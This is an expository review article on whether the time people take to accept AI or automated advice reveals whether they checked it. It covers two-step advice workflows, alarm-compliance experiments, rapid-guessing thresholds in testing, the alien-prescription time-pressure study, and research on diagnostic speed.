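# Decision latency and deliberation time as indicators of reliance on automated advice

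## What is being timed when a person accepts advice

Decision latency is the time a person takes to respond to something. In research on automated advice, it usually means the time between a machine's recommendation and the person's answer. Software can easily record it for every case, and it seems to bear on whether the person checked the advice before accepting it, which is otherwise hard to determine. Acceptance time is a narrower term that covers only cases where the person accepts the advice, measured from when the advice appears to when the person accepts it.

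Suppose an AI reading appears beside a chest radiograph on a physician's screen, reporting a small collection of fluid at the base of the left lung. Four seconds later the physician clicks "accept". The log entry would be the same whether the physician never looked at the film or had already studied it for two minutes and needed four seconds to see that the AI's reading matched. It would also be the same if the fluid was so plain that any doctor would spot it at a glance, or if the physician looked, misjudged the film in the same way the AI did, and agreed in good faith.

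Whether the physician checked the reading has to be inferred from the four seconds measured. This is a separate question from whether a wrong reading would have got through, which is what matters to the patient. The inference usually concerns deliberation time, the part of the recorded time that the physician spends weighing the film and the reading, which no timer records directly.

### Overreliance and unexamined acceptance

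Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define it this way in a review of 22 experiments, and pair it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Unexamined acceptance means accepting advice without verification, that is, without first comparing it with the evidence. Overreliance depends on how the case turned out, unexamined acceptance on what the person did, and the two come apart in half of the possible cases:

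| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked, then accepted** | Correct result | Overreliance: the check missed the fault |
| **Accepted unchecked** | Unexamined acceptance, correct result, no error left behind | Unexamined acceptance and overreliance |

Careless acceptance of correct advice is the hardest case to detect. Suppose an AI is right on 95 films out of 100 and a physician accepts all 100 readings without looking at the films. An auditor who checks the final diagnoses a year later will find five errors, but no sign that the other 95 acceptances were just as careless. A colleague who studied every film and missed the same five errors would have the same record. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to count, which is a large part of the appeal of timing people instead.

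Most experiments nevertheless grade acceptance by outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that measures only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts each trial by whether the participant followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right, but not by whether the participant checked the advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so a participant who accepted all its advice without checking would have responded appropriately (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) 75% of the time. That is higher than the average under any of the interfaces, which was 61.8% with the plainest and 66.9% with the richest. The paper attributes the differences between interfaces to how often people followed the AI, and finds no improvement in how well they told good advice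 from bad.

Grading reliance by outcome can also be too harsh. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a task on which the person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. An unsure person who defers to the AI is acting sensibly, yet if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case, the decision counts as inappropriate under the outcome-based definition. They prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, which considers whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable when the AI has a good track record. But a person who always defers is only as accurate as the AI alone.

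### Where the clock starts and stops

The meaning of four seconds depends heavily on what the person had seen before they began. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, distinguish two arrangements. In a one-step workflow the advice appears together with the case. In a two-step workflow the person sees the case alone, records a first answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Written out roughly, the recorded times are:

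- One-step: time = studying the case + reading the advice + weighing it + moving the mouse + idling
- Two-step, after the advice appears: time = reading the advice + weighing it + any second look at the case + moving the mouse + idling

Each line gives the total time but not how long the physician spent on each activity. In the one-step workflow, a physician who takes 40 seconds may have spent 38 of them on the film and two on the advice, or the reverse. Subtracting a typical film-reading time doesn't separate the two, because the activities overlap. Once the words "fluid, left base" are on the screen, they guide where the physician looks.

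A two-step workflow times each stage separately, which changes what counts as fast. A physician who studies the film for two minutes, records "fluid on the left", sees the AI agree and clicks after four seconds has spent 124 seconds on the case. In a one-step workflow, four seconds would be the total time. Some software falls between the two, showing the AI's reading only on request and not requiring a first answer. The physician may have done all the work before asking, but a timer that starts when the reading appears doesn't count that work.

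Laboratory evidence comes mostly from two-step designs, which record a person's first answer before showing the advice. The advantage is that researchers can see when the person switches from that answer to the machine's. Raees and Papangelis count 20 of their 22 experiments as two-step or multi-step, and four as showing the advice alongside the case (some used both). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. This is narrower than accepting wrong advice, because it excludes cases such as a physician who had already misread the film before the AI gave the same wrong reading.

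According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first answer and the advice agree. This is a problem for using decision time to measure reliance, because people decide fastest when the advice matches their first answer. Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict whether university students would drop out, and found that the time to a final answer fell to about 54% of its usual length when the AI agreed with the first answer.

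The two-step workflow that provides the separate timers may itself change how people treat advice. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI.

Researchers must decide what counts as the moment the advice appears. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) started timing when a prediction appeared without an explanation, but when an explanation appeared word by word, timing started only after the last word. Participants who read along had done most of their reading before timing began, and may have already made up their minds. Spillner and colleagues instead timed the whole stage after the first answer, including reading, so the times in the two experiments measure different things.

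The end point of the measurement is also a problem, though a smaller one. The timer stops at a click, but a physician could accept the reading and then check the film again before signing the report, and the recorded time would leave out that check.

### What else the seconds contain

Reading can take longer than everything else being timed. Spillner and colleagues showed some participants the AI's suggestion with no explanation and gave others the same kind of information about the AI's reasons as colored highlighting, a bar chart or text. Compared with no explanation, highlighting multiplied the time to the final answer by about 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.0. Adding a text explanation would therefore turn a four-second acceptance into a sixteen-second one. Some of the extra twelve seconds may be spent thinking, but much of it is presumably spent reading. People also carry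 their pace from one stage to the next. By the same statistical model, someone who took twice as long over the first answer took roughly 18% longer over the final one.

The recorded time also includes finding the button and any interruptions, such as a phone call or a colleague walking in. Interruptions can add minutes, but no response can take less than zero seconds, so response times cluster at the short end with a long tail to the right. In the dropout experiment, the median time to the final answer was 5.9 seconds and the mean was 13.2, with some participants taking several minutes over a single task.

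A single very long time can distort an ordinary average. Suppose a physician accepts five readings after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 180 seconds. The mean is 39.6 seconds, which is not close to any of the five times, while the median is 5. Analysts often take logarithms instead, which turn equal ratios into equal distances, so that going from 2 seconds to 4 counts as much as going from 30 to 60. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 9 seconds here, so the long case still raises the average, but by much less.

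Taking logarithms seems to suit the dropout data. If the logarithms of the times were normally distributed, a median of 5.9 seconds and a mean of 13.2 seconds would imply a standard deviation of about 26 seconds, with about 45% of times under five seconds. Spillner and colleagues report a standard deviation of 29.5 seconds, and participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

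However, no transformation can separate thinking from idling. A three-minute trial may reflect careful reading or a break from the task. Short times are also hard to interpret. Spillner and colleagues checked them for participants who had clicked through without engaging and found no obvious outliers, so any cutoff for a "too fast" acceptance would need a basis other than the shape of the data.

A standard for interpreting decision time might be based on how long a check takes, but that varies enormously with the task. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. Finding a way through may require an exhaustive search, but if the AI draws its path, a person can verify it by following the line. In their contrasting example, the AI misjudges a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced it. A reader can study the highlights for a long time and still not know whether the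 verdict is right. A person may therefore properly check the path in four seconds but not the verdict on the review, even after a minute with the highlights.

### Speed of response to alarms

The idea of judging people's dependence on a machine by their speed predates AI advice and comes from experiments on alarms in human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the positive predictive value of a warning, which is the share of warnings that are genuine. Even a very sensitive detector can have a low positive predictive value when the danger is rare, because false warnings outnumber true ones. Participants did a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties based on their tracking accuracy and response speed.

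Participants answered quickly when most warnings were genuine and mostly slowly when few were. When the share of genuine warnings was middle to low, the times split into a fast group and a slow group, so an average would have described neither. Getty and colleagues also found these strategies close to optimal for the payoffs on offer, so participants were right to respond quickly to a trustworthy alarm.

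The field takes the terms "compliance" and "reliance" from Joachim Meyer. Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. These terms can mislead readers from the AI literature, where "overreliance" includes accepting a wrong recommendation. In Meyer's terms, a physician who clicks "accept" on a finding is complying.

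Speed soon became part of the concept of compliance. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, describes compliance as how rapidly and accurately a person responds to an alert. Colcombe considers rapid compliance often good, but warns of a pilot who changes course in response to a collision alert without verifying it.

In an experiment from the same year, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For some of them, a synthetic voice announced when the gauge left its safe range. Students whose alarm was never wrong responded to it in 0.41 seconds on average. Another group, whose alarm gave 32 false alerts along with 40 true ones, took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to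 the true ones. They still agreed with 93% of those true alerts, so Dixon and colleagues concluded that the students spent the extra time double-checking the gauge.

It is plausible that the students took longer because they were checking the gauge, but the delay alone doesn't establish this. They might have hesitated over whether to believe the voice without looking at the gauge. Their choices are better evidence, because the same group agreed with only 35% of the false alerts. Since the voice sounded the same for true and false alerts, they must have been getting information from the gauge at least some of the time. They still accepted that 35% despite responding slowly and apparently checking.

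Delays were also easier to interpret in the alarm experiments than they are in a hospital. Dixon and colleagues' students saw the same kind of gauge on every trial and had instructions to press the button as quickly as possible, so a longer delay could reasonably suggest a check. Radiographs differ in difficulty, physicians differ in skill, and nobody has told them to hurry. Researchers disagree about how far the same inference applies in hospitals. Some take quick acceptance as a sign that the advice went unexamined, and so as a warning that wrong advice may be accepted. Others hold that speed mostly reflects easy cases, prior agreement and skill, and that a short time alone is no reason for suspicion. A third group holds that response times mean little unless they are analyzed together with the choices, using a model of the decision such as one in which evidence builds up to a threshold.

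## The view that quick acceptance means the advice was not checked

People who treat quick acceptance as a warning sign base their case on the fact that checking takes time. To check an AI's reading of a chest radiograph, a physician has to read it, find the spot on the film that it describes, look at that spot and decide whether the two match. Each step takes some minimum time, even for an expert, and the sum of these minimums is the shortest time in which anyone could check the reading. A physician who accepted the reading faster than that did not check it.

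Suppose the AI's interpretation of a film is 40 words long. Someone who reads four words a second needs ten seconds just to read it. A physician who sees the film and the interpretation together for the first time and clicks "accept" after four seconds can't have read the interpretation and compared it with the film.

An auditor can make this argument without knowing what the physician was thinking or whether the reading was right. It therefore also applies when a physician carelessly accepts correct advice, which can't be detected from the final diagnoses. Nor can a physician explain the speed by skill, because a properly set minimum time already allows for the fastest expert. Critics of health insurers reason similarly about doctors who sign off denials of claims within seconds.

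The argument depends on when the person could first have looked at the evidence. In a two-step workflow, the physician may have done most of the checking before the advice arrives, so the minimum time needed to check has to be compared with the whole time since the film appeared. A quick response to the advice shows at most that the physician didn't look at the film again.

### How testing researchers identify rapid guesses

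Educational testing has relied on this reasoning for two decades. Students who take a test that doesn't affect their grades often stop trying and pick answers without reading the questions. Testing researchers call this rapid guessing, and they look for answers that came too quickly for the student to have considered the question. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a score for each student, called response-time effort:

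response-time effort = answers that took at least the threshold time ÷ all answers

A student who reaches the response-time threshold on 34 of 40 questions scores 0.85, and researchers commonly drop students who score below 0.9. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes the development of a survey for quantum computing students, used a threshold of five seconds for every question after comparing several methods. It calls response time an imperfect measure because students could leave the page mid-survey.

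A single threshold applies the same five seconds to a long word problem and a simple sum, so other methods estimate a separate threshold for each question. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, describe the two they consider most promising. The cumulative proportion method assumes that guesses are right only as often as chance predicts, or 25% of the time with four options. It calculates the share of correct answers among all answers given up to each point in time, and puts the threshold at the last point where that share crosses 25%. The mixture log-normal method ignores correctness and assumes that response times form two overlapping humps, one of guesses and one of real attempts. It puts the threshold at the lowest point between them.

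Both methods often fail to produce a threshold. Holopainen and colleagues tried them on 98 mathematics questions that Finnish students answered in PISA 2022, an international school assessment. The cumulative proportion method gave a threshold for 64 questions and the mixture method for 68. Different methods can also give very different thresholds for the same question. For one question with a median response time of 40 seconds, the candidate thresholds, including some from the paper's new methods, ranged from 7 to 159 seconds. Holopainen and colleagues considered only the 7-second threshold suitable.

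These estimated thresholds are also less certain than a true floor, which lies below any time in which a check is possible. An estimated threshold divides two groups whose times overlap, so it misclassifies some real attempts as guesses. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, a simulation study of five such methods, describes these errors as inevitable. In its simulations, the cumulative proportion method set a threshold in a notable proportion of cases even when nobody was guessing.

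### From test questions to advice

Much of the method would also apply to advice. A hospital could estimate the minimum time needed to check a reading of each type of film, then calculate the share of a physician's acceptances that took at least that long. A physician who accepted 200 readings, 30 of them too quickly to have checked them, would score 0.85.

When a student's fast answers on a four-option test are right only 25% of the time, the low accuracy confirms that the student was guessing. Accuracy would not provide the same check on fast acceptances of AI advice. Unchecked acceptances are as accurate as the AI itself, so if the AI is good, a careless user's results look like an expert's.

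A hospital could test this view indirectly by comparing how often physicians accept right and wrong advice at each speed. Suppose physicians who respond within five seconds accept 98% of the right readings and 98% of the wrong ones. Whatever they are doing in those five seconds, it isn't helping them tell right readings from wrong ones. If physicians who take longer than eight seconds accept right readings more often than wrong ones, they are presumably doing some useful checking. The hospital would need a set of films for which it already knew the correct readings.

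Holopainen and colleagues' own approach can do without correct answers. For each possible cutoff, it measures how much it helps to know whether a response was fast or slow when predicting what the response was. The measure is called mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the response and X records whether it came before or after the cutoff. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. For example, a physician makes 100 decisions about AI readings, 40 of them within five seconds. The physician accepts all 40 of those readings, and accepts 36 and rejects 24 of the other 60. H(Y) is then 0.795 bits and H(Y | X) is 0.583 bits, so a five-second cutoff reduces the uncertainty by 0.212 bits. The method repeats this calculation for other cutoffs and picks the one that gives the largest reduction.

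A log of acceptances and rejections would be enough for this calculation, but the best cutoff might only separate easy films from hard ones. Holopainen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk on tests, where the cutoff may separate fast, weak students from slow, strong ones. The method also fails when every response is the same, because there is no uncertainty for the times to reduce and every cutoff yields zero. It would therefore miss a physician who accepts every reading, who is probably the one an auditor would most want to find.

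### The alien-prescription experiments

Most acceptances take longer than any plausible minimum time needed to check the advice. For these, the view has to rest on a looser claim, that people who take less time are less likely to have checked even when they had time to. This claim is about behavior and needs experimental evidence.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules. One had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog caused low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treated the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Tranquilizers were the best choice because they used four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also satisfied the rules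 but used only three, so they were "suboptimal" and earned half a point.

The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a suboptimal one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 70%. It gave a short reason with each recommendation. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle (one-step), some saw it only after giving a first answer (two-step), and some got a random mix of one-step advice, two-step advice and no advice. A smaller group never received advice.

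In the first experiment, 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks. In alternate blocks they saw two timers, one counting down the block and the other suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per alien. People who had worked with the timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made it harder to compare timed and untimed blocks. Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned 316 new participants in the second experiment to a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without them.

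| Experiment | Timers | Workflow | Seconds per alien | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | One-step | 48 | 74% | 51% |
| First | No | Two-step | 65 | 75% | 37% |
| First | Yes | One-step | 39 | 72% | 56% |
| First | Yes | Two-step | 56 | 75% | 42% |
| Second | No | One-step | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Second | No | Two-step | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Second | Yes | One-step | 41 | 74% | 59% |
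| Second | Yes | Two-step | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or suboptimal recommendations that participants accepted. In the second experiment, the timers nearly halved the time people spent on one-step advice and raised overreliance on it from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. The corresponding rise in the first experiment, from 51% to 56%, could easily have been due to chance.

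The second experiment supports the looser claim better than a comparison of naturally fast and slow people could, because participants didn't choose whether to have timers. It fits the idea that people who are short of time accept the AI's advice without checking it. But a countdown may also make people anxious or narrow their attention, in which case having less time would be only part of the cause.

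Overreliance also did not always rise when people took less time. Participants with the mixed format sped up under the timers, from 76 seconds to 54, while their overreliance went from 50% to 44%. The margins of error are wide enough that this fall may be noise, but there is no sign of a rise. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider a first answer usually made them rely on the AI less.

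One result from the mixed format favors the view. Without timers, people who got one-step advice only some of the time overrelied on it more than people who always got it, and they answered faster (60 seconds versus 76). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They found no significant scarcity effect under time pressure.

The measure of overreliance includes some people who did check the advice. If the AI had recommended vitamins for the alien with brain fog, a participant could have traced the rules, confirmed that vitamins worked and accepted them. Swaroop and colleagues would count that as overreliance because tranquilizers were better, but the participant would have had to work through the other rules as well to find that out. So the extra overreliance under time pressure may come partly from people who checked the recommended medicine but not the alternatives.

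Under the timers in the second experiment, one-step participants overrelied 15 percentage points more than two-step participants but scored only two points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score difference was small largely because the AI's advice was less than the best on 40% of puzzles, so 15 points of extra overreliance affected about 6% of all puzzles, and participants still earned half a point on some of those. One-step participants also saved 14 seconds per alien, and Swaroop and colleagues conclude that one-step advice offered the better tradeoff under time pressure. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed error, which were minor here because participants were choosing medicines for imaginary aliens.

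### Do people who overrely answer faster?

Swaroop and colleagues also ranked participants by how much they overrelied and split them into two equal groups. Those who overrelied more in the first half of the second experiment tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. This group also answered faster on average, as the researchers had expected.

The strength of that link is hard to judge because the printed statistics don't make sense as described. The paper reports correlations of −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without, each with 136 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001. In a sample of that size, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.64, and it would take a correlation of about −0.28 to reach the printed significance. The paper does report a correlation of −0.28 elsewhere, between overreliance and neuroticism, but it gives a p-value of 0.07, and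 a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.001.

These numbers are most likely slopes from a logistic regression, which the paper uses for other predictions about the same two groups, though this is a guess. A slope depends on the units of measurement, so it can be tiny and still highly significant. If so, −0.04 would mean that each extra second of average response time cuts the odds of belonging to the high-overreliance group by about 4%, and ten extra seconds cut them by about a third. Without timers, ten extra seconds would cut the odds by about 18%. Both effects would be sizable.

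The format of the advice may account for some of the link between speed and overreliance. The degrees of freedom match the total number of participants in the three formats with advice, which suggests that the analysis combined them. Under the timers, one-step participants were faster and more prone to overreliance than the rest, so combining the formats would create a link even if speed and overreliance were unrelated within each format. Without timers, the three formats took almost the same time, so this explanation fails there.

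Each participant's average response time includes every puzzle, whether the advice was right or wrong and whether the participant took it or not. The averages therefore show that people who work quickly tend to miss more of the AI's errors, but not that a particular four-second acceptance is more likely to be a mistake than a forty-second one.

### Detecting a hostile ship

A naval simulation gives a more direct count of how much evidence people gathered. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) showed participants a screen with their own ship and six others. One of the six was hostile, either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it by copying its movements. Participants moved their own ship one step at a time and watched how the others responded. About a quarter of the ships' movements were random, so one or two steps revealed little.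 From the sixth step on, an automated aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile.

Participants who took more steps were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.37 in trials with the aid and 0.33 in trials without it. Steps are a better measure than seconds in one respect, since answering the phone adds seconds but no steps.

However, the aid also became more accurate as a trial went on. In simulations, its accuracy leveled off at 94% after about 24 steps, compared with an average of 87% in the experiment. A participant who ignored the other ships, pressed the arrow keys at random and copied the highlight at the end would have done better by taking more steps. The correlation in trials with the aid may therefore reflect waiting for the aid to improve as well as checking. Waiting can't explain the similar correlation in trials without the aid, where extra steps helped only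 if participants used what they saw.

Participants' agreement rates are further evidence that they did some checking of their own. They followed the aid 71% of the time when it was wrong and, as the paper's overall figures imply, roughly 89% of the time when it was right. Someone who always copied the highlight would have agreed every time. Even so, 71% is a lot of overreliance from people who had to take at least five steps before seeing the aid's choice. The required steps ensured that they had some evidence of their own, but not that they would use it against the aid.

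Comparing speeds alone can also be misleading. With the aid, participants took about 16 steps on average instead of 20, and their accuracy rose by roughly 25 percentage points, to 75%. An auditor who looked only at the step counts might have worried that people were gathering less evidence with the aid, although they were making far fewer mistakes.

### Times above the floor

Knowing the minimum time needed to check advice makes it possible to rule out a check, but not to confirm one. If a check takes at least ten seconds, a physician who accepts the advice after four seconds can't have done one. A physician who accepts it after forty seconds had time to check, but may have spent that time on something else.

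The alien experiments illustrate that clearing the floor does not establish that a participant checked the advice. Swaroop and colleagues applied a rough floor of their own, removing participants who spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles, so everyone in the table above had cleared it. One-step participants under time pressure averaged 41 seconds per alien and still followed 59% of the wrong or suboptimal advice.

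Longer deliberation can even accompany more overreliance. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants with more at stake deliberated longer. They also deferred to the AI more often when it was wrong, although this difference was only a trend. Perhaps they used the extra time to talk themselves out of a correct first answer. Anyone who took longer times as a sign of better checking would have wrongly ranked this group above the one with less at stake.

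Another weakness of comparing fast and slow people is that they differ in more than speed. Someone who wants to finish and collect the payment will hurry through every puzzle and accept whatever the AI suggests. Someone who finds the rules confusing may give up early and defer to the AI, which might be sensible if the AI is better at the task. Both people are fast and overrely on the AI, but they need different remedies. The first person, if made to wait, might just get bored and accept the same advice later, while the second may need training more than time.

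Swaroop and colleagues found that two-step advice seemed to help participants who overrelied. On hard puzzles in the mixed format, under time pressure, their accuracy was 55% with one-step advice and 70% with two-step advice. The two-step format took longer, but it also made them work out an answer before they saw the AI's, so the extra time may not explain the improvement. Comparing each person's quick and slow answers would remove lasting differences in effort and ability between people. It would not remove differences between puzzles, and people presumably answer quickly on the ones they find easy.

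## The view that quick acceptance means an easy case, prior agreement or skill

Defenders of quick acceptance point out that careful physicians often accept an AI's reading quickly. Fluid on an X-ray may be obvious at a glance, or the physician may have found it before seeing the AI's reading. The physician may also barely look at the X-ray, having learned from several hundred earlier readings that this AI almost never gets fluid wrong, although it often mistakes old scars for tumors.

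A physician who checks every film can still accept the AI's reading quickly if the evidence is plain or she had already reached the same conclusion. Quick acceptance based on learned trust is harder to defend, because a physician who trusts the AI may well have accepted its reading without checking it. She would then have to argue that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

Prior agreement probably accounts for many quick acceptances. It roughly halved decision times in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, and a good physician and a good AI agree on most films. Suppose the only question is whether a film shows fluid, the AI is right 95% of the time, the physician alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of films and both be wrong on 0.5%. A physician who accepts only the readings that match their own will therefore be wrong in about one acceptance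 in 170, compared with one in 20 for someone who accepts everything.

The physician's and the AI's mistakes are probably related, though, because a film that misleads the AI may also mislead the physician. If the physician misreads half of the films that the AI gets wrong, about one acceptance in 36 will be wrong. That is still better than accepting every reading, but the wrong acceptances will probably be as quick as the right ones, since the AI's reading matches the physician's opinion in both cases.

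### When a check is not worth the effort

The defense of learned trust draws on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) set out and tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, often unknowingly, between engaging with a task and relying on the AI. Engaging means doing the task alone or verifying the AI's answer, which takes time and mental effort. Relying takes almost no effort but lets the AI's errors through. On this account, overreliance depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much the person values it, and is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking.

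In a simple version of the comparison, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c is the cost of the check. For example, a clerk might approve the expense codes that an AI assigns to invoices. If the clerk earns $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents. A check catches 90% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $5 to correct later.

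| Situation | AI wrong | Loss per error | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | $5 | $0.09 | $0.50 | Skip |
| Higher stakes | 2% | $100 | $1.80 | $0.50 | Check |
| Worse AI | 20% | $5 | $0.90 | $0.50 | Check |
| Five-second check | 2% | $5 | $0.09 | $0.04 | Check |

In the starting case, the clerk does better to accept every code without reading it. Checking becomes the better choice if the stakes are higher, the AI is worse, or a check takes only five seconds. With five-second checks, the clerk should check every invoice, but the log would look much like that of a clerk who never checks.

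Checks can also introduce errors. If the clerk wrongly overrides 1% of the correct codes, that costs about 5 cents per invoice, more than half of what a check saves in the starting case.

A more serious difficulty is that the person who would do the checking may not be the one harmed by errors. Checking a reading takes the physician's time, but a missed error mostly harms the patient. The physician may therefore skip checks that would be well worth doing if the patient's interests counted fully. In such cases, the account explains why people don't check but doesn't justify their failure to do so.

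Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When they saw only the suggested exit, they had to solve the maze to check it, and they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones.

Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the others. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than giving no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so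 it may not eliminate overreliance.

In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The estimated effect was 0.93. If that figure is in log odds, as it probably is, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the one-cent bonus. However, *Raising the Stakes* found the opposite trend, which suggests that higher stakes don't always help.

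The maze results support the idea that people check less when a check is harder or matters less to them, although Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred this from the errors people accepted, without observing the checking itself. They also caution that a low-stakes puzzle may be a poor guide to medicine or law. The results only partly support defenders of quick acceptance, because if people skip checks mainly when checking is hard, their quick acceptances should be fairly safe on easy cases but much less safe on hard ones.

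### Speed and accuracy in diagnosis without AI

Research on doctors working without AI offers better evidence that fast decisions can be good ones. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) found that faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. The study asked 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a licensing examination to diagnose 25 written cases each. It tested the common theory that diagnostic errors come mainly from fast, intuitive thinking and that slow, analytical thinking prevents them.

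This pattern held in 23 of the 25 individual cases. Everyone who diagnoses the same case faces the same text and symptoms, so the faster graduates can't simply have had easier cases. General medical knowledge doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because it remained when Sherbino and colleagues controlled for examination scores. Familiarity with the particular disease may be part of the explanation, since graduates with more experience of the diagnosis were more accurate in 19 of the 25 cases.

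Specialists show the same combination of speed and accuracy. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, expert gastroenterologists took an average of 5.5 seconds to answer and got 77% of cases right, while second-year medical students took 8.2 seconds and got 62% right. An auditor who flagged every answer under six seconds would have flagged the typical specialist's answers but not the typical student's. Accuracy was 61% on hard cases and 77% on easy ones, but response times did not differ significantly. Speed in this experiment was therefore a better sign of skill than of an easy case.

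If fast diagnoses are accurate because the doctor recognizes the disease, telling doctors to slow down shouldn't help much. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 cases to second-year residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They told 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The second group took 89 seconds per case and the first took 69, but their accuracy was almost identical (45.0% versus 44.5%). Both groups got more than half of the cases wrong, so there was room for improvement.

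In both groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. This is probably because residents spent longer on the cases they struggled with, and the extra time didn't help without the necessary knowledge.

The study gave the two instructions to different year groups instead of randomly assigning them within one year group. If the 2011 residents happened to be weaker, the comparison could have missed a real benefit from slowing down. This study and the one by Sherbino and colleagues also both recruited doctors who had taken the same examination in 2010. The two studies may therefore share participants and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

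Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, raised the further objection that the faster participants in both studies may simply have been better diagnosticians. They therefore compared each doctor's correct diagnoses with that doctor's incorrect ones. Their 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. This comparison does not remove differences between cases, and Staal and colleagues acknowledge that residents may have solved the easier cases both quickly and correctly.

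Before the test, the residents had judged how likely certain diagnoses, supplied by the researchers, were for other, similar patients. In an exploratory analysis, residents who wrongly gave one of those diagnoses to a test patient took 115 seconds on average, the same as for correct diagnoses, while other mistakes took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of mistake could be due to chance, and only 28 residents made the first kind. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who mistakenly thinks they recognize a disease may be as quick as one who recognizes it correctly.

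*Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that speed alone doesn't show whether a doctor relied on intuition or analysis. It also argues that the ease and accuracy of a diagnosis depend more on how characteristic the patient's symptoms are of the disease.

These findings are hard to apply to AI advice, because a doctor who diagnoses a patient alone has no answer to copy and must know something to be both fast and reliably right. With a good AI, a person without that knowledge can be both by accepting its answers. The studies of unaided diagnosis therefore show that skilled people can be fast, but not that people who quickly accept advice are skilled.

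An experiment closer to the situation with AI is reported in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*. Residents took longer over cases that came with a wrong suggested diagnosis than over cases that came with a right one. They would have had no obvious reason to do so if they had ignored the cases and copied the suggestions, so they were probably doing some checking. Yet the time they took did not differ significantly between the cases they got right and the cases they got wrong. They apparently slowed down when something didn't fit, but this did not guarantee that they would find the right answer.

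### Following advice and following it quickly

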